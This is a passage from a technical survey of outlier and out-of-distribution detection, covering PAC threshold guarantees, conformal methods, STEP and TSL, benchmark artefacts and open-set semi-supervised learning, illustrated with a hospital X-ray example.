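For a threshold $t$, let $F_{\text{in}}(t)$ be the share of ID inputs that score $t$ or less, which is the share the detector accepts. Define $F_{\text{pool}}(t)$ and $F_{\text{out}}(t)$ in the same way for the pool and the outliers, so that $F_{\text{out}}(t)$ is the miss rate. In this notation, the previous section's equation for the accepted share of the pool is

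$$F_{\text{pool}}(t) = (1-\pi)F_{\text{in}}(t) + \pi F_{\text{out}}(t)$$

Solving for the miss rate gives

$$F_{\text{out}}(t) = \frac{F_{\text{pool}}(t) - (1-\pi)F_{\text{in}}(t)}{\pi}$$

The hospital can measure both shares on the right, so if it knows π it can calculate the miss rate at any threshold without labelled outliers. Suppose π is 10%. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images and 89% of the pool, the miss rate is (0.89 − 0.9 × 0.95)/0.1, or 35%. At a lower threshold that accepts 80% of ID images and 72.5% of the pool, the miss rate is 5%. The lower threshold therefore catches 95% of the viral cases, but it also raises false alarms on 20% of ID images.

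The algorithm calculates this miss rate at every score in the two samples and picks the highest threshold where the rate is at most a chosen value $q$, which keeps false alarms as low as possible. With finite samples, the calculated miss rate can fluctuate as the threshold rises, and can even be negative. Liu and colleagues tried smoothing it into a proper rising curve, but in simulations with π = 0.1 and 10,000 inputs in each sample, this raised the average false-alarm rate from 2.7% to 19.2%, while the detection rate rose only from 95.1% to 96.4%.

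### How much data the guarantee needs

Dividing by π magnifies sampling error, as it did in Blanchard and colleagues' bound. Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper takes this into account. Let each sample contain $n$ inputs, and choose a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. If

$$n > \frac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{2-\pi}{\pi}\right)^2$$

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the threshold catches at least 1 − $q$ − ε of the outliers. This kind of guarantee, which holds with high probability and up to a tolerance, is called probably approximately correct, or PAC.

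The proof uses a standard inequality that limits how much the measured curve $F$ can differ from the true one at any threshold. The error in the miss rate is at most 1/π times the pool's error plus (1 − π)/π times the ID sample's error. This total is at most ε if both errors are at most πε/(2 − π), and the formula gives the sample size needed for this to hold with the required probability. For ε = 0.05 and π = 0.1, each curve has to be accurate to about 0.26 percentage points.

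With ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 315,000 ID inputs and as many pool inputs when π = 0.1, or 34.6 million of each when π = 0.01. If $q$ is also 0.05, these samples guarantee a detection rate of 90%. To guarantee 95% when π = 0.1, the hospital could set both $q$ and ε to 0.025, which requires about 1.26 million inputs in each sample.

A larger pool can't make up for a shortage of ID data. In *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) extended the analysis to ID samples and pools of different sizes. They found that, when outliers are rare, a fixed budget is best split almost evenly between the two. By their formula, even a hospital with an unlimited pool would need about 60,000 ID images for ε = 0.05 at π = 0.1. With 300 ID images, ε would be 0.71, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless.

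The theorem also requires the ID distribution to be the same in both samples. Future outliers must come from the same distribution as those in the pool, although their share may change, so the guarantee doesn't cover new kinds of outliers. Liu and colleagues add that such a guarantee makes no sense against an adversary, who can choose outliers to evade the detector. The proof assumes that the score is fixed in advance, so the hospital shouldn't measure $F_{\text{in}}$ on images that trained the detector.

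### Why an upper bound on π is enough, and what it costs

The formula for the miss rate can also be written as

$$F_{\text{out}}(t) = F_{\text{in}}(t) - \frac{F_{\text{in}}(t) - F_{\text{pool}}(t)}{\pi}$$

Liu and colleagues call a score admissible if, at every threshold, the detector accepts at least as large a share of ID inputs as of the pool. The fraction is then never negative, so overestimating π makes the calculated miss rate too high. The algorithm then lowers the threshold, and the true miss rate is below the calculated one. The guarantee therefore still holds, with the upper bound in place of π in the sample-size formula.

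Too small a π has the opposite effect. If the hospital assumes 8% when the truth is 10%, it calculates a miss rate of 20% at a threshold where the true rate is 35%. The lower limits on π from the previous section are therefore unsafe here, and no method can derive a valid and informative upper limit from the data without further assumptions.

Overestimating π can cause many false alarms, even with unlimited data and a perfect score that ranks every viral case above every known case. If π is 10% but the hospital assumes 11%, the extra percentage point consists of ID images, which make up one in eleven of the supposed outliers. To catch 95% of the supposed outliers, the algorithm has to flag 45% of all ID images. If the hospital assumes 15%, it has to flag 85%. The hospital would avoid false alarms altogether only if its bound on π were below about 10.5%.

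### Experiments

Liu and colleagues first ran simulations with nine measurements per input, three or four of which were shifted in each outlier. They scored inputs with an Isolation Forest, which splits the data at random and gives high scores to points that take few splits to isolate. They set $q$ to 0.05, so a perfectly estimated threshold would catch 95% of outliers. They took the detection rate reached in 95 of 100 runs and reported the sample size the theorem would require for that rate. The fourth column below converts those sizes back into rates.

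| π | Inputs per sample | Average detection rate | Rate reached in 95 of 100 runs | Average false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 71.0% | 39% | 3.3% |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 88.4% | 76% | 3.0% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 91.8% | 85% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 90.6% | 78% | 10.1% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 93.4% | 88% | 1.7% |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 95.1% | 92% | 2.7% |

The method can work with far less data than the theorem requires. At π = 0.1, it caught 92% of outliers in 95 of 100 runs with 10,000 inputs per sample, whereas the theorem would require about 862,000 per sample for the same result. Detection falls well short of 95% when samples are small or outliers are rare. One likely reason is that the algorithm picks the highest qualifying threshold, which favours thresholds whose estimated miss rates are too low by chance.

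In both papers, the method was also tested on real data, with some classes treated as ID and the rest as outliers. In the first paper, false alarm rates on six datasets from the public UCI repository ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%. In the 2022 paper, the same experiments with different sample sizes gave rates from 0.06% to 85%. The table shows the 2022 results for π = 0.1 and $q$ = 0.05, measured on pool inputs that were not used to set the threshold. The last column shows the results when the algorithm was run with an assumed π of 10.8%.

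| Dataset | Inputs per sample | Outliers caught | False alarms | False alarms, assuming 10.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 8,777 | 95.2% | 0.2% | 17.4% |
| Page blocks | 1,112 | 90.5% | 18.8% | 25.4% |
| Optical digits | 1,492 | 90.8% | 23.1% | 29.6% |
| Letter recognition | 802 | 89.8% | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| MNIST | 10,000 | 93.6% | 34.0% | 42.7% |
| Landsat | 1,600 | 90.2% | 34.8% | 42.6% |
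| Tiny ImageNet | 5,263 | 91.2% | 63.8% | 67.8% |
| Covertype | 10,000 | 91.9% | 79.0% | 81.6% |

Detection rates are all within about five percentage points of the target, though the theorem guarantees only 67% for 10,000 inputs. The false alarm rate depends almost entirely on the score. On Covertype, a dataset of forest types, the Isolation Forest caught about 92% of outliers but also flagged 79% of ordinary inputs. Flagging 92% of inputs at random would catch as many outliers, with a false alarm rate of 92%. On Tiny ImageNet, where the outliers were photographs from 800 unseen classes, the score was the negative of the classifier's highest class probability. A hospital using a detector with the same error rates would roughly meet its target, but doctors would have to look at nearly two thirds of the ordinary cases.

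The 2022 paper adds an upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate. With 10,000 ID images, the limit is about 1.5 percentage points above the measured rate. The hospital can't choose both error rates, because the overlap between ID and outlier scores may rule out the combination it wants. *PAC-Wrap* (2022) provides guarantees on both by letting the detector abstain when a score falls in an ambiguous range.

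### Estimating π first

If nobody can supply a bound, the hospital can use an estimate of π. Liu and colleagues compared nine estimators in simulations and combined five of them with their algorithm on the six UCI datasets. On the larger datasets, most came close to the true π and gave detection rates and false alarms near those for the true value. One, SPY, consistently overestimated π and caused many false alarms. Two others tended to underestimate it. Both train a classifier to separate ID data from the pool, then calculate the previous section's lower limit without its margins of error.

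In these experiments, classifiers trained to separate ID data from the pool gave better scores on Covertype than the Isolation Forest did. This suggests that when scores are weak, the pool can improve the ranking as well as set the threshold. However, a threshold based on an estimated π does not guarantee the detection rate, because the estimate may be too low.

Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, estimate a probability distribution for π from unlabelled data alone by combining the scores of several detectors. On 22 datasets, the distribution was well calibrated, and thresholds based on its mean worked better than several alternatives. They set the threshold so that the share of inputs flagged equals the estimated π. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't guarantee a detection rate. If π is 10% and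 the detector flags 10% of inputs, but half of those are false alarms, it misses half of the outliers.

### Labelling part of the pool

Liu and colleagues suggest that the hospital could get its bound on π by inspecting a sample of the pool. But if doctors can recognise the new disease when they look for it, they can use the outliers they find to set the threshold directly. With 59 randomly sampled outliers, a threshold just below their lowest score catches at least 95% of outliers with 95% confidence. This is because the chance that all 59 come from the top 95% of outlier scores is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. At π = 0.1, finding 59 outliers means labelling about 590 pool images, much less work than collecting 1.26 million images twice.

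*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) describes a way to collect such labels while the detector is in use. An expert labels every flagged input, and each accepted input also has a small probability $p$ of being labelled. Counting each missed outlier found this way 1/$p$ times makes up for the unchecked inputs and gives an unbiased estimate of the miss rate. (The paper calls misses false positives.) The threshold must then keep an upper confidence limit on the miss rate below the user's target. The method needs no estimate of π, but the checks take time to become useful. In the first section's example, the detector accepts 939 of the week's 1,000 X-rays, including eight of the new disease. Checking 5% of them means reading about 47 extra images a week and finding a missed case roughly every two and a half weeks.

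*ASAT* (2025) updates the score along with the threshold, and its confidence limits hold throughout deployment. It assumes that the experts' labels are correct and that the distributions don't change.

### Conformal thresholds and contaminated reference data

Most of the recent work on guaranteed thresholds limits false alarms. Conformal prediction compares a new input's score with the scores of $n$ reference inputs. If $k$ of them score at least as high, the new input's p-value is $(k+1)/(n+1)$. When the new input is ID and the reference inputs are a clean ID sample, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so flagging inputs with p-values of at most α gives a false-alarm rate of at most α. This holds for any score and sample size, and doesn't require knowing π. But the reference data must be known to be ID, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026)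 notes.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, examined what happens when the reference set contains outliers. Suppose the hospital uses 1,000 pool images as its reference set, 50 of them viral, and sets α to 2%. About 20 reference images then score above the threshold. If 15 of these are viral, only five of the 950 known cases are above the threshold, so the false-alarm rate is about 0.5%. This is within the 2% limit, but the threshold is higher than necessary, so the detector misses more outliers than it needs to. Bashari and colleagues prove that contamination has this effect whenever outliers tend to score higher than ID data. If outliers tend to score lower, the false-alarm rate can exceed α.

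Bashari and colleagues have experts label the reference inputs with the highest scores, then remove only the confirmed outliers. They tested this with CIFAR-10 as ID data and six other image datasets as outliers, with 5% contamination, α = 1% and 50 labels. The uncleaned reference set gave 0.4% false alarms. Cleaning raised this to 0.8% and caught 1.79 times as many outliers as the uncleaned set, while a perfectly clean set would have caught 1.96 times as many. Removing the top 5% of scores without labelling them raised false alarms to 3.6%. Using the 50 labels to build a small clean reference set caught nothing, because with 50 reference inputs no p-value can be lower than 1/51, or about 2%, which is above α. They leave open how to use a small clean set to clean a large contaminated one safely.

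Other conformal methods limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among flagged inputs. *Full conformal novelty detection* (2025) does so with limited reference data, and *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) also uses the unlabelled test inputs to calculate its p-values. This limit doesn't control misses, because a detector that flags nothing satisfies it.

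These guarantees also fail if ID data differ between the reference set and the test set. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, give an example from simulated particle collisions. Physicists look for a new particle in one range of masses and use neighbouring ranges as the reference. The classifier's scores were correlated with mass, so ordinary collisions in the search range looked anomalous. Taken at face value, the scores implied a discovery at about 46 standard deviations, even though there was no new particle. Reweighting the reference data removed the false signal and required no labels.

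## Detection from a few hundred labels: STEP and TSL

The guarantees in the last two sections require thousands of ID examples, and the threshold methods also need an outlier score that already works. A hospital with a few hundred labelled X-rays may have neither. *STEP* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2021) addresses this case, using 250 labelled images from CIFAR-10 (25 per class) and 400 from CIFAR-100 (four per class). For each dataset, the pool contains the rest of the 50,000 training images, without labels, and about 9,000 outliers, so π is roughly 15%. STEP uses the pool to learn features and find which images are similar. Unlike the pool method of Blanchard and colleagues, it never trains a classifier to distinguish the pool from the ID data.

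### Mahalanobis distance and its covariance matrix

A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers called features. One simple outlier score is the distance from an image's features to the average features of the nearest known class. Ordinary distance counts a difference of one unit equally in every direction, even if ID images vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this with the covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together:

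$$\mathrm{MD}(x,y)=\sqrt{(x-y)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(x-y)}$$

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5 among ID images. An image that differs from its class average by 3 in the first feature is at a Mahalanobis distance of 1. If it differs by 3 in the second feature instead, the distance is 6.

The hospital has to estimate this matrix from its labelled images, and with 200 features the matrix has 20,100 separate entries. Suppose the features are in fact uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. With 50,000 labelled images, the estimated variance ranges from about 0.88 to 1.13 depending on the direction. With 250 images, it ranges from about 0.01 to 3.6. The distance then gives a difference in the lowest-variance direction about 18 times as much weight as the same difference in the highest-variance direction, when the two should count equally.

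If features outnumber images, the estimated covariance matrix has zero variance in some directions and so has no inverse, as simulations in *Shrinkage estimation of large covariance matrices using multiple shrinkage targets* (2018) confirm. STEP joins features from several layers, so its features probably outnumber its labelled images. The STEP paper uses the inverse in its equations but doesn't specify a remedy.

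A standard remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix, the covariance matrix that features would have if they all varied equally and independently. *A Geometric Unification of Distributionally Robust Covariance Estimators* (2024) notes that the result always has an inverse. In the example, an equal mix would cut the distortion from 18-fold to about twofold. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) uses shrinkage for anomaly detection and sets the proportions of the mix with Ledoit and Wolf's formula. Zhou and colleagues don't list a shrunken covariance matrix among their comparisons, so we can't tell how much of STEP's advantage this simpler fix would provide.

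### How STEP works

STEP uses Mahalanobis distance only between close neighbours, on the assumption that longer distances are less reliable. It first uses SimCLR, a self-supervised method, to train a network on all the images, labelled and unlabelled. SimCLR makes two random variants of each image by cropping, flipping and recolouring it. The network learns to give the two variants similar features and different images dissimilar ones.

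STEP then estimates $\hat\Sigma$ from the labelled images and links every image to its 12 nearest neighbours by Mahalanobis distance. Finally, it learns a projection $P$ that moves the images into a new space. Ideally, $P$ would spread all the images as far apart as possible while keeping each one at its original distance from its neighbours:

$$\max_P \sum_{i,j}\lVert Px_i-Px_j\rVert \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert Px_i-Px_n\rVert=\mathrm{MD}(x_i,x_n)\ \text{ for every neighbour } x_n \text{ of } x_i$$

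Zhou and colleagues can't optimise this directly, so they approximate it with two losses. Each training step draws a random pair of images, $x_i$ and $x_j$, and a random neighbour $x_n$ of $x_i$, and then reduces the sum of

$$L_{\text{keep}}=\max\big(0,\ \lVert Px_i-Px_n\rVert-\mathrm{MD}(x_i,x_n)\big),\qquad L_{\text{unzip}}=-\lVert Px_i-Px_j\rVert$$

$L_{\text{keep}}$ penalises neighbours that move further apart than they were, and $L_{\text{unzip}}$ rewards distance between any two images. The outlier score is the distance to the nearest class average $\mu_c$ in the new space:

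$$s(x)=\min_c\lVert Px-P\mu_c\rVert$$

For example, suppose the only known class has its average at (0, 0) in the plane, with ID images at (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and outliers at (0, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 2). Suppose also that Mahalanobis distance equals ordinary distance. The ID image at (3, 0) scores 3, while the outliers score 2, 2.24 and 2.83, so an ID image has the highest score. If each point is linked to its nearest neighbour, every link runs along one of the two rows. A projection that triples the vertical coordinate leaves every link at length 1, so $L_{\text{keep}}$ stays at zero. It also moves the outliers to (0, 6), (1, 6) and (2, 6), where they score between 6 and 6.4. The ID image at (3, 0) still scores 3, because a chain of links connects it to the class average.

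This works only if the links follow the boundary between ID data and outliers. If X-rays of the viral pneumonia have cases of bacterial pneumonia among their nearest neighbours, $L_{\text{keep}}$ holds the two groups together. STEP can also push ID data away from the class averages as if they were outliers. This could happen to an unusual form of tuberculosis with no labelled example if it forms its own group in the pool, with few links to the other cases.

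The two losses also don't enforce the original constraint. Neighbours are closer together than random pairs on average, so enlarging the whole space lowers $L_{\text{unzip}}$ by more than it raises $L_{\text{keep}}$. If $P$ is linear, the summed losses let it grow without limit. In practice, a penalty on large weights and a fixed number of training rounds limit its growth. Uniform enlargement does no harm by itself, because it doesn't change the ranking of the scores.

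### ODIN, Mahalanobis and UOOD

Zhou and colleagues compare STEP with three earlier methods, all of which start from the same pretrained network. ODIN, which Liang, Li and Srikant introduced in 2017, scores an image by its highest class probability, with two changes. It divides the classifier's outputs by a large constant before converting them to probabilities, and it alters the image slightly in the direction that makes the classifier more confident. Both changes tend to raise confidence more for ID images than for outliers. The Mahalanobis method measures an image's distance to the nearest class average at each layer of the network, then combines these distances using weights chosen on a validation set that includes known outliers.

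UOOD, by Yu and Aizawa (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy*, also trains on a pool. Its network has two classifiers on top of shared features. Both learn to classify the labelled images correctly, and on pool images they learn to disagree. The measure of disagreement is

$$d(x)=H(p_1(x))-H(p_2(x))$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two classifiers' probabilities and $H$ is entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. Raising $d$ makes the first classifier undecided and the second one certain. The labelled images hold the two together on ID data, so the disagreement should end up mainly on outliers. The training loss is zero once the average of $d$ over the pool reaches 1.2. At test time, the outlier score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.

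With 50,000 labels, UOOD had an FPR95 of at most 1.9% on all of Yu and Aizawa's CIFAR benchmarks. But it used the unlabelled test images as its pool, and half of them were outliers. It also used another 1,000 images, labelled as ID or outlier, for tuning and for deciding when to stop.

UOOD depends on the share of outliers more than these results suggest. When Yu and Aizawa used 9,000 ID images and only 500 outliers, the outliers alone couldn't raise the average $d$ to 1.2, since $d$ cannot exceed 4.6 with 100 classes. The classifiers had to disagree on ID images too. The average $d$ on those images rose from 0.05 to 1.08, and the error rate at the best threshold rose from 0.7% to 3.8%. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, only about 15% of the pool are outliers, so the same problem would arise if they trained on the whole pool and kept the target of 1.2.

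The outliers come from two collections of photographs, TinyImageNet (objects in 200 classes) and LSUN (scenes). Each collection has two versions, one with the photographs cropped to 32 × 32 pixels and one with them shrunk to that size. The table gives the average AUROC over five runs. An asterisk marks methods that used labelled outliers for validation.

| ID data | Outliers | ODIN | Mahalanobis* | UOOD | UOOD* | STEP |
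|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 0.810 | 0.877 | 0.905 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, resized | 0.591 | 0.869 | 0.847 | 0.926 | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, cropped | 0.762 | 0.977 | 0.969 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, resized | 0.691 | 0.904 | 0.809 | 0.978 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 0.617 | 0.712 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
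| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, resized | 0.545 | 0.739 | 0.848 | 0.953 | 0.935 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, cropped | 0.470 | 0.939 | 0.975 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN, resized | 0.521 | 0.785 | 0.976 | 0.990 | 0.982 |

ODIN, which relies on a good classifier, performs close to chance on CIFAR-100. STEP has the highest AUROC in six of the eight comparisons. Its FPR95 is practically zero on cropped images but rises to 17.6% for CIFAR-10 against resized TinyImageNet.

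On CIFAR-100, UOOD with outlier validation beats STEP on both sets of resized images, with an FPR95 of 11.1% against 23.2% on TinyImageNet and 2.4% against 8.3% on LSUN. Zhou and colleagues reply that a good validation set of outliers is nearly impossible to build. But on resized LSUN, UOOD has a lower FPR95 than STEP even without one, at 4.9%. The validation set matters most for stability, because UOOD's AUROC swings widely during training even as its loss falls, which makes it hard to tell when to stop without known outliers. With CIFAR-10 and resized LSUN, UOOD's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.24 between runs, compared with 0.002 for STEP.

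Zhou and colleagues also added STEP's components one at a time. With CIFAR-10 and resized TinyImageNet, Mahalanobis distance on the pretrained features already gave an AUROC of 0.910, despite the poorly estimated covariance matrix. Measuring distance along chains of neighbours gave 0.913. Spreading the images apart without $L_{\text{keep}}$ lowered the AUROC to 0.796, and the complete method reached 0.956. Much of the performance therefore comes from features learned on the pool, and the rest from the projection.

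### Test outliers in the pool

In the main experiments, the unlabelled pool included the test outliers but not the test ID images, so the evaluation was partly transductive.

The supplement to *STEP* reports a test on other sources of outliers. The pool contained CIFAR-10 and resized TinyImageNet, and the test outliers came from that source or from four others, including iSUN, another collection of scenes. The AUROCs were:

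| Test outliers | Mahalanobis | UOOD | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, resized (in the pool) | 0.752 | 0.944 | 0.956 |
| LSUN, resized | 0.811 | 0.984 | 0.983 |
| iSUN, resized | 0.744 | 0.967 | 0.974 |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 0.557 | 0.698 | 0.932 |
| LSUN, cropped | 0.177 | 0.572 | 0.917 |

STEP's performance drops much less than the other methods' on unfamiliar outlier sources. Zhou and colleagues attribute the competitors' drop to their outlier validation sets, which tie the models to one kind of outlier. That doesn't explain why UOOD does better on resized LSUN and iSUN than on the source it trained on, and fails only on cropped images. All the methods seem to transfer better between sets of resized images than from resized to cropped images. The cropped and resized versions of TinyImageNet come from the same photographs, so how the images were processed appears to matter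 more than what they depict.

A few hundred labelled images also give only a rough estimate of the threshold. STEP offers no guarantee on either error, and Zhou and colleagues name the lack of theory as its main limitation.

### Artefacts in cropped and resized images

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, had already found that a faulty resizing procedure left artificial noise in the versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet that Liang and colleagues released with ODIN and that STEP also uses. To see how much this noise helps a detector, they measured each image's smoothness by adding up the squared differences between adjacent pixels. They used the difference between this total and its average over the CIFAR-10 training images as the outlier score. The score requires no neural network and takes no account of what an image depicts.

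This score had an AUROC of 0.957 on resized LSUN and 0.905 on resized TinyImageNet. Tack and colleagues made new versions of both datasets with a correct resizing procedure, and the AUROC fell to 0.441 and 0.528, about the level of guessing. The AUROC of their own detector, which learns from unlabelled ID images, fell from 0.975 to 0.903 on LSUN and from 0.976 to 0.933 on TinyImageNet.

These figures make the CIFAR-10 results look less impressive. On resized TinyImageNet, the smoothness score beats ODIN, the Mahalanobis method and UOOD without outlier validation, and STEP beats the smoothness score by only 0.05. STEP may well recognise unfamiliar objects too, but we can't tell from this benchmark how much of its success depends on doing so. The hospital would have the same problem if it tested a detector on viral cases that all came from a different scanner.

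The artefacts that Tack and colleagues found don't affect the cropped sets, but these sets are easy for other reasons. In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) modelled only the colour values of individual pixels in CIFAR-10. The model's average precision (the share of flagged images that are outliers, averaged over thresholds) was 97% on cropped TinyImageNet and at least 99% on the resized sets. It was only 58% on cropped LSUN, but most of those images are patches of uniform colour and texture, and measuring edge strength alone gave about 87.5%. When the outliers were a held-out class of CIFAR-10, the pixel model scored 11%, about the same as guessing.

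Ahmed and Courville also point out that TinyImageNet contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are CIFAR-10 classes. To get a perfect score on this benchmark, a detector has to flag a photograph of a dog because it comes from the wrong dataset. Flagging a known class for that reason would be a false alarm in a hospital.

### TSL: grading the neighbours

*Topological Structure Learning for Weakly-Supervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) keeps STEP's general plan and label counts but changes which pairs of images the projection moves. STEP treats all 12 neighbours of an image alike and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart, even when both images belong to the same class. STEP also uses the labels only to calculate the class averages and the covariance matrix.

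TSL starts with the same SimCLR pretraining and the same search for 12 nearest neighbours by Mahalanobis distance. It then sorts the pairs of images into four kinds:

| Pair | Effect of the projection |
|---|---|
| Two labelled images of the same class | Pulled to within 0.1 times their Mahalanobis distance |
| Close neighbours: each is among the other's 12 nearest | Pulled to within 0.5 times their Mahalanobis distance |
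| Loose neighbours: only one is among the other's 12 nearest | Allowed up to 6 times their Mahalanobis distance |
| Distant pairs: one lies outside the other's 48,000 nearest | Pushed apart until they are at least 3 units apart |

The losses for the first three kinds have the same form as $L_{\text{keep}}$, with the Mahalanobis distance multiplied by 0.1, 0.5 or 6. The loss for distant pairs is

$$L_{\text{far}}=\max\big(0,\ 3-\lVert Px_i-Px_j\rVert\big)$$

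TSL minimises the sum of all four loss terms and uses the same final score as STEP. $L_{\text{far}}$ stops decreasing at a distance of 3 units, so enlarging the space indefinitely can't keep lowering the loss. Only about 11,000 of the roughly 59,000 images count as distant from any given image, so the projection rarely pushes similar images apart.

In the earlier example, suppose there is another outlier at (3, 1.2). Its nearest neighbour is the ID image at (3, 0), but that image is closer to the one at (2, 0), so the two are not mutual nearest neighbours. Tripling the vertical coordinate increases the distance between them from 1.2 to 3.6. STEP's $L_{\text{keep}}$ adds a penalty of 2.4 for this increase, which discourages the separation. TSL adds no penalty because it treats the two as loose neighbours, which may be up to 7.2 apart.

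He et al. reran STEP for their comparison. The table shows FPR95 on the resized sets. Both methods are nearly perfect on the cropped sets.

| ID data | Resized outliers | UOOD with outlier validation (Zhou and colleagues) | STEP (Zhou and colleagues) | STEP (He and colleagues) | TSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 19.6% | 17.6% | 20.7% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 6.5% | 4.5% | 3.1% | 0.5% |
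| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 11.1% | 23.2% | 13.5% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 2.4% | 8.3% | 9.8% | 1.8% |

TSL has the lowest miss rate in every row, including the CIFAR-100 cases where STEP did worse than UOOD. But the two sets of STEP results differ by almost ten percentage points in the third row, so small differences between the papers mean little. TSL also has more settings to choose. The factor of 6 for loose neighbours gave the highest AUROC on CIFAR-100 against resized TinyImageNet, one of the test benchmarks. The choice of factor probably matters little, since AUROC stayed between 0.983 and 0.990 for all the values He and colleagues tried between 1 and 20.

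He and colleagues added TSL's changes to STEP one after another, and each one helped. In a single run with CIFAR-10 and resized TinyImageNet, graded neighbours lowered FPR95 from 20.4% to 13.4%, pushing apart only distant pairs lowered it to 7.4%, and pulling together labelled images of the same class lowered it to 2.8%. None of these changes improves the covariance matrix, which TSL still estimates from the same few hundred labels.

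He and colleagues also tested the methods on outliers that were not in the pool. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, they put 80% of resized TinyImageNet in the pool and tested on the other 20%. STEP's FPR95 rose from 20.7% to 29.3%, while TSL's was almost unchanged at 5.1%. FPR95 was higher when the pool and test outliers were processed differently. With cropped TinyImageNet in the pool and the resized version as test outliers, it was 58.7% for STEP and 42.7% for TSL. With the two versions swapped, it was 57.3% for STEP and 34.3% for TSL.

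The most informative experiment comparing STEP and TSL took both ID data and outliers from CIFAR-10, so the methods could not rely on differences in processing between datasets. The six animal classes were ID, with 25 labels each, and the four vehicle classes were outliers. On test images from outside the pool, TSL had an AUROC of 0.939 and an FPR95 of 24.9%, compared with 0.907 and 41.9% for STEP. Results on the pool itself were only slightly better, so the methods had not merely memorised it. Both methods did much worse than their near-perfect scores on the other benchmarks, even though 40% of this pool were outliers and vehicles look quite unlike animals. A new lung disease would probably be harder to distinguish from known ones and make up a much smaller share of the pool.

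## Classifying and rejecting with one model: OpenMatch, AIOL and SemiHOC

STEP and TSL only produce an outlier score. The hospital also needs a diagnosis for each patient with a known disease, and a classifier trained on a few hundred X-rays would often be wrong. In open-set semi-supervised learning, one model learns from a small labelled set and a mixed pool to classify ID inputs and reject outliers. The two tasks can conflict, because standard methods for improving a classifier with unlabelled data assume that every pool image belongs to a known class.

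### Pseudo-labels and consistency training

FixMatch (2020) combines the pseudo-labelling described in the first section with consistency training, which teaches the classifier to give similar predictions for different versions of the same image. It makes two copies of each pool image, one slightly altered, for example by shifting it a few pixels, and one heavily distorted. If the classifier gives a class a probability above a threshold such as 0.95 on the slightly altered copy, FixMatch trains it to predict that class on the distorted copy too.

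This can spread a few labels across a large pool. At first, the classifier may be confident only about textbook cases of tuberculosis. Learning to recognise distorted versions of them makes it confident about less typical cases, which then receive pseudo-labels. But the same process can also label outliers as the known classes they resemble, as in the first section's example of viral pneumonia.

Sun and Wang (2022) show this absorption clearly in *Exploiting Mixed Unlabeled Data for Detecting Samples of Seen and Unseen Out-of-Distribution*. They trained FixMatch with 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels and a pool that also contained 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. With the classifier's confidence as the score, the AUROC was 0.446 on new ImageNet photographs and averaged 0.854 on outliers from datasets that weren't in the pool. Training on the labelled images alone gave 0.662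 and 0.651 respectively. FixMatch had become better at detecting unseen outliers, but it tended to assign higher confidence to the kind of outlier it had trained on than to ID images.

### How outliers in the pool harm classification

In *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning with Out of Distribution Data*, Zhao, Killamsetty and colleagues (2020) measured how much outliers in the unlabelled pool harm classification. One of their datasets has two interlocking crescents of points, one per class, with six labelled points and 2,000 unlabelled ID points. They used virtual adversarial training, a form of consistency training that alters each input in the direction that changes the prediction most. A network trained only on the six labelled points was 84.4% accurate. The table shows its accuracy when it also trained on pools with different shares of outliers.

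| Outliers | Batch normalisation | 25% outliers | 50% outliers | 75% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the class boundary | No | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Far from the class boundary | Yes | 60.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Near the class boundary | No | 87.3% | 83.4% | 82.4% |
| Near the class boundary | Yes | 84.7% | 82.3% | 80.4% |

Batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks, subtracts each feature's mean over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among ID images, and half the batch is outliers with values near 100. The batch then has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 50, so ID values of −1 and 1 become −1.02 and −0.98, and the network can hardly tell them apart. This explains why outliers far from the ID data can reduce accuracy to the level of guessing, even though they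 do no harm without batch normalisation.

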